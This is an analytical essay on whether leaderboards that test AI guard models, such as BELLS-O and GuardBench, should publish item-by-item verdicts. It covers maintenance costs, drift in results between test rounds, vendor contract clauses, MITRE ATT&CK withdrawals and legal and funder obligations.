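CeSIA reviews each request for its datasets. If it received ten requests a week and spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take about 130 hours a year. Publishing verdicts openly might reduce this work, because fewer people would need to apply.

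Scoring errors are harder to plan for. A maintainer who has kept the raw replies can correct an error without running the model again, but must then check the new verdicts, replace the file and tell people who used the old one. With a verdict table, the correction also affects more published results. Each of the 24 systems on the input test belongs to 23 pairs and 253 groups of three, and changing its verdicts can alter the results for all of them.

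Vendors will also send complaints, some of them fair. For example, CeSIA tested Lakera Guard with its default policy, and Lakera could reasonably object that customers adjust the policy. BELLS-O covers 17 developers, so even one exchange with each after every release would take a small team a lot of time.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security vendors and testers, has a standard for how testers should notify vendors of a test and take their comments. The maintainer of a guard-model leaderboard could do something similar by giving vendors two weeks before release to report errors in their own column. Complaints would then arrive together, and a vendor could not delay publication by replying late.

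If all this took two days a month at $400 a day, the labour would cost $9,600 a year, about four times as much as the monthly test runs. Both the days and the rate are guesses, but labour would still cost more even if both were double the true figures.

### How results age

Waibl and colleagues compare two rounds of content-moderation tests, about six months apart. Detection rates changed by no more than two percentage points for 17 of 22 systems on the input test and for 16 on the output test. The table lists every system with a larger change on either test.

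| System | Change on input | Change on output | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkGuard | +9.0 | +9.5 | How the software reads replies |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.9 | +4.0 | How the software reads replies |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | +1.2 | −3.2 | How the software reads replies |
| ShieldGemma-2B | −6.5 | −8.6 | Temperature set to zero |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.3 | +7.0 | Written refusals no longer count as misses |
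| Lakera Guard | −1.2 | +7.8 | Probably an update by Lakera |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.3 | +0.2 | Unknown |
| GPT-5-nano | −3.0 | 0.0 | Unknown |

Eight of the eleven large changes came from the team's own scoring rules and settings. A maintainer could avoid most such changes by settling its rules early, or by applying new rules to the old replies. The other three seem to come from the companies that run the systems.

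The earlier output run included 100 hate-speech pairs that the team has since removed. Their removal could explain all of Lakera's gain if Lakera Guard had missed about 92 of them. That seems unlikely, since it catches 83 of the 100 hate-speech prompts on the input test. An update is the better explanation, as Waibl and colleagues conclude.

All three of these systems are hosted services. None of the ten downloadable guard models changed by more than two points for any reason outside the team's control. A file on the maintainer's own disk doesn't change, so a maintainer has little reason to retest downloadable models every month. It could retest only the hosted services on both content-moderation sets, for about $93 a year. Their vendors have already had the chance to log these prompts, so retesting would expose little more.

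Some of the systems most likely to change are also hard to retest. Usage limits restricted Lakera Guard to four output runs instead of five, and analyze-text to one input run.

Other systems become unavailable, as Grok 4.1 Fast did. Anthropic has since deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning it advises customers to move to another model. Verdicts from either model are now of historical interest.

### When one member changes

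GPT-5.2's detection rate on the input test fell by 4.3 points, so it missed about 47 more prompts than before. If a buyer runs it with a second guard model, the number of joint misses (prompts that both models miss) could rise by anything from zero, if the second model catches all 47, to 47, if it catches none. The old joint-miss count for every pair that includes GPT-5.2 is therefore out of date, and the new detection rate doesn't show how much it has changed.

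A few changes can therefore affect a large share of combinations. Of the 22 systems with earlier input results, three changed (Lakera Guard, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano). At least one of them appears in 60 of the 231 possible pairs (26%) and 571 of the 1,540 possible groups of three (37%).

When a system changes but the prompts stay the same, the maintainer only has to rerun that system and replace its column. Anyone can then recompute the combinations. Rerunning GPT-5.2 on the input test costs 69 cents. A maintainer that publishes only finished results for combinations would have to recompute and republish every combination that includes GPT-5.2.

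If every column has a date, a buyer can see that one guard model's verdicts are a month old and another's are a year old, and give the older ones less weight. If the column also gives the exact version, the buyer can still install the tested version of a downloadable model, but the tested version of a hosted service may no longer exist.

Dates also can't reveal a change that nobody has noticed, such as new misses that leave a hosted model's detection rate where it was.

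CeSIA could find out how common this is, since it has run 22 systems twice. If it still has the replies from the first run, it could score both runs under the current rules and publish the two tables. Buyers would then learn whether pairs of systems have the same joint misses six months later, or whether an old table is useless for choosing between pairs. This would probably help them more than another month of new results.

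### Can vendors refuse?

A vendor can use its contract to try to stop customers from publishing test results. Terms that forbid this are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's product look slow. Maintainers usually have to accept a vendor's terms before testing its hosted guard model, so they should check whether the terms include a DeWitt clause.

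Such a clause would normally cover published averages as well as verdicts. A maintainer that already publishes a vendor's detection rate has found no such clause, obtained permission or decided to take the risk, so releasing the verdicts too adds less risk than it might seem. Verdicts could be riskier than averages under a different kind of term. Some AI companies forbid customers to use a model's output to build competing products, and a verdict is output. If the maintainer released verdicts under a licence that allowed any use, such a company could object even though it had accepted the averages.

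A contract doesn't guarantee that a vendor can block publication. In 2017 the security company CrowdStrike sued the testing firm NSS Labs to stop it from publishing test results for a CrowdStrike product. A US court refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released the results. But NSS Labs was a commercial firm that could pay lawyers. A letter from a vendor's legal department might be enough to stop a small non-profit.

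This risk is much lower for downloadable models. IBM, for example, offers Granite Guardian under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't prohibit publishing test results. At least 15 of the 24 systems on the BELLS-O input test have public weights. If every other vendor refused, the table would still cover 105 of the 276 pairs, including all ten pairs of the five best detectors.

For jailbreaks the loss would be much greater. Four of the five systems with the highest detection rates on those sets are closed services.

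Sometimes the maintainer itself forbids publication. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing AILuminate benchmark results other than the official ones. The rule is clearly meant to stop developers from advertising scores on the practice prompts as official. But it also stops outsiders who run the public prompts from publishing the item-by-item results that MLCommons doesn't release.

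### What security testing suggests

Vendors can also stop cooperating. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run public tests of security products, called ATT&CK Evaluations, since 2019. Its staff imitate known attackers and record what each product detects. Vendors choose whether to take part. According to Techzine, 30 did in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

Three of the largest vendors withdrew from the 2025 round of MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. Microsoft announced its decision in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September (Infosecurity Magazine, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025). All three gave similar reasons. Microsoft wanted to focus its resources on its own security programme and products, Selvaraj wrote in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* (2025). SentinelOne (2025) also cited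 its product work, and Palo Alto Networks said it was changing the focus of its engineering and testing resources.

These withdrawals are weak evidence that publishing detailed results drives vendors away. MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step of an attack, and it had published detailed results for years while about 30 vendors took part. The three statements contain no complaint about publication. Most of the decline also came before these withdrawals, since ten fewer vendors took part in 2024 than in 2023.

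The stated reasons may be incomplete, since a company that expected a poor result would probably not say so. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, Forrester, an analyst firm that advises buyers, also attributes the smaller number of participants partly to vendors putting their own product work first, and mentions market conditions and changes in the threats as likely factors. It adds that independent tests are particularly useful when the data is shared.

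The effort required of vendors is the more convincing explanation for the MITRE withdrawals. SecurityWeek reports that the companies said the evaluations took a lot of resources. A guard-model leaderboard requires almost none from vendors, because the maintainer can send prompts to a public service or download the model without their help. For the same reason, many vendors couldn't leave such a board if they wanted to. The MITRE withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that vendors would leave a guard-model board over a verdict table.

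MITRE's experience does support a different worry, that vendors will quote detailed results selectively. Palo Alto Networks advertised 100% detection of attack techniques in the two rounds before it withdrew. SecurityWeek quotes a general warning that any vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only its flattering results, used unrealistic settings or treated the test as a contest. Vendors could likewise advertise flattering combinations from a guard-model verdict table, but readers could use the table to repeat the calculation and see what the vendor had left out.

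VirusTotal publishes antivirus engines' verdicts but advises against using them to compare products, because the versions it runs may behave differently from those that customers install. Hosted guard models with adjustable policies have the same problem, and a leaderboard maintainer could likewise publish their verdicts with a warning.

### Why a maintainer might owe buyers the data

Releasing the data is easy, but that doesn't oblige a leaderboard to do it. Arguments that a leaderboard has a duty to release are based on its purpose, funding or influence, and some are much stronger than others.

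CeSIA presents BELLS-O as a basis for selecting safeguards, which is a good reason to release whatever helps people select them. But the published rates already serve buyers well if they want a single guard model. The argument for release is stronger when a maintainer recommends several layers. Artificial Analysis explains that input and output filters are meant to catch different failures. It tested only prompts, so its results can't show whether the filters do this. But because it has described the benefit of layers to buyers, it has some reason to publish the data it does have on where guard models' failures overlap.

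A more familiar reason to release the results is that taxpayers helped pay for them. The UK AI Security Institute gave the BELLS-O project a grant, and researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created GuardBench. Releasing the results would cost very little more. Public funders commonly accept exceptions for dangerous material, which would cover CeSIA's harmful answers but not a table of verdicts without text.

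However, a grant obliges researchers to release data only if its terms require it. Partial funding also weakens the moral case for requiring release, since students and volunteers may have done much of the work. That case is stronger for GuardBench because its creators worked for a public body.

If a vendor pays for a comparison, that is a reason to let readers check the results. Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether NVIDIA, its partner in the comparison, paid for the work. It ran all of NVIDIA's guard models with formats or instructions that NVIDIA had documented, but wrote the safety policies itself for IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The difference is justifiable because those three models are built to take a policy from the user. But IBM or Google might suspect that a better policy would have raised its model's score.

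With the individual verdicts, they could see which prompts their models got wrong under the policy and judge whether the policy's wording caused the errors. Artificial Analysis has less reason than most maintainers to withhold the verdicts, because its prompts are already public.

### Influence on buyers

The operators of a leaderboard that affects what people buy arguably have some responsibility for how buyers use the rankings. Vendors use them too. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, for example, announces that Granite Guardian models hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, including the first three. The top four models scored 85% or 86%, while the best model from NVIDIA or Meta scored 82%.

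This shows that IBM expected buyers to care about the ranking, but it isn't good evidence that the ranking changed what people chose. IBM Research also mentions nearly 36,000 downloads of the top three models, but most of those downloads probably predate the leaderboard, which had gone live only the week before.

The same ranking could easily mislead a buyer who wanted two guard models. The obvious choice would be two of the top three, which are all versions of Granite Guardian. IBM made the third-placed model by removing layers from a larger version. Any two of these models seem likely to share most of their misses, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make similar errors. A model in twelfth place from another company might add much more, but the buyer couldn't tell that from the ranking.

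For this reason, a leaderboard's influence is probably the strongest ground for a duty to release data. If a maintainer knows that buyers combine guard models and that its ranking can lead them to choose a poor pair, it should publish the data that would correct the mistake and takes little effort to release. The duty grows with the leaderboard's influence, so it is weak for a student project that few buyers have heard of.

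The same argument does not mean that maintainers must keep the results current. A buyer can see from the date that a table is a year old, but one who multiplies two miss rates may not know that the answer is several times too low. It would be unfair to require a small non-profit to run tests forever because it once published useful data. If the results become too old, the maintainer can mark the board as retired and leave the files online.

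### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main duties on companies that develop, import, distribute or use AI systems. A leaderboard maintainer doesn't become one of these by testing other companies' products and publishing the results. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but this doesn't oblige those who run them to release anything. A vendor that maintains a leaderboard, such as White Circle, may have duties for the guard models it sells, though not because it ranks them.

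Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies it. Waibl and colleagues aligned three of their harm categories with risks named in the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They expect this to help companies that have to show they cover those risks. A developer that relied on two filters for this purpose would need to know how the filters perform together, and could ask CeSIA for the data. Neither the Act nor the Code would require CeSIA to provide it.

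NIST's 2026 guidance on automated benchmarks is voluntary, so NIST can't penalise a maintainer who ignores it. But the guidance can influence what evaluators consider good practice, and agencies or customers can write it into contracts.

California's AB 1405 concerns a state register of AI auditors. A maintainer that tests 24 products on its own initiative has no client and certifies nothing, so it looks more like a product reviewer than an auditor. If a vendor pays a maintainer to assess its product, the maintainer might count as an auditor, depending on how the statute defines the term. Even then, registration wouldn't by itself require anyone to publish verdicts.

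### Who could require release in practice

Funders have the most direct power to require release. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could require the recipient of its next benchmark grant to release a verdict table without the prompts, and add a few thousand dollars for the labour. Knowing this from the start, the maintainer could store its results in a suitable form and choose vendors' services with the release in mind.

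Academic conferences could also ask for release. The BELLS-O paper includes the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on which authors state whether they provide open access to data and code. Waibl and colleagues answer yes but don't mention individual verdicts. If NeurIPS also asked for results on each test item, authors would have to release them or explain why not. A conference couldn't require this of leaderboard operators who never submit a paper.

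Large buyers, such as a government department or a bank, could instead require each guard-model vendor to permit publication of its test verdicts as a condition of sale. That would remove the contract problem for closed services, where a maintainer has the least power. A small company could not insist on this, but it could ask the maintainer for the discordant counts of the two or three pairs it is considering. Someone with the files could produce them in a few minutes.
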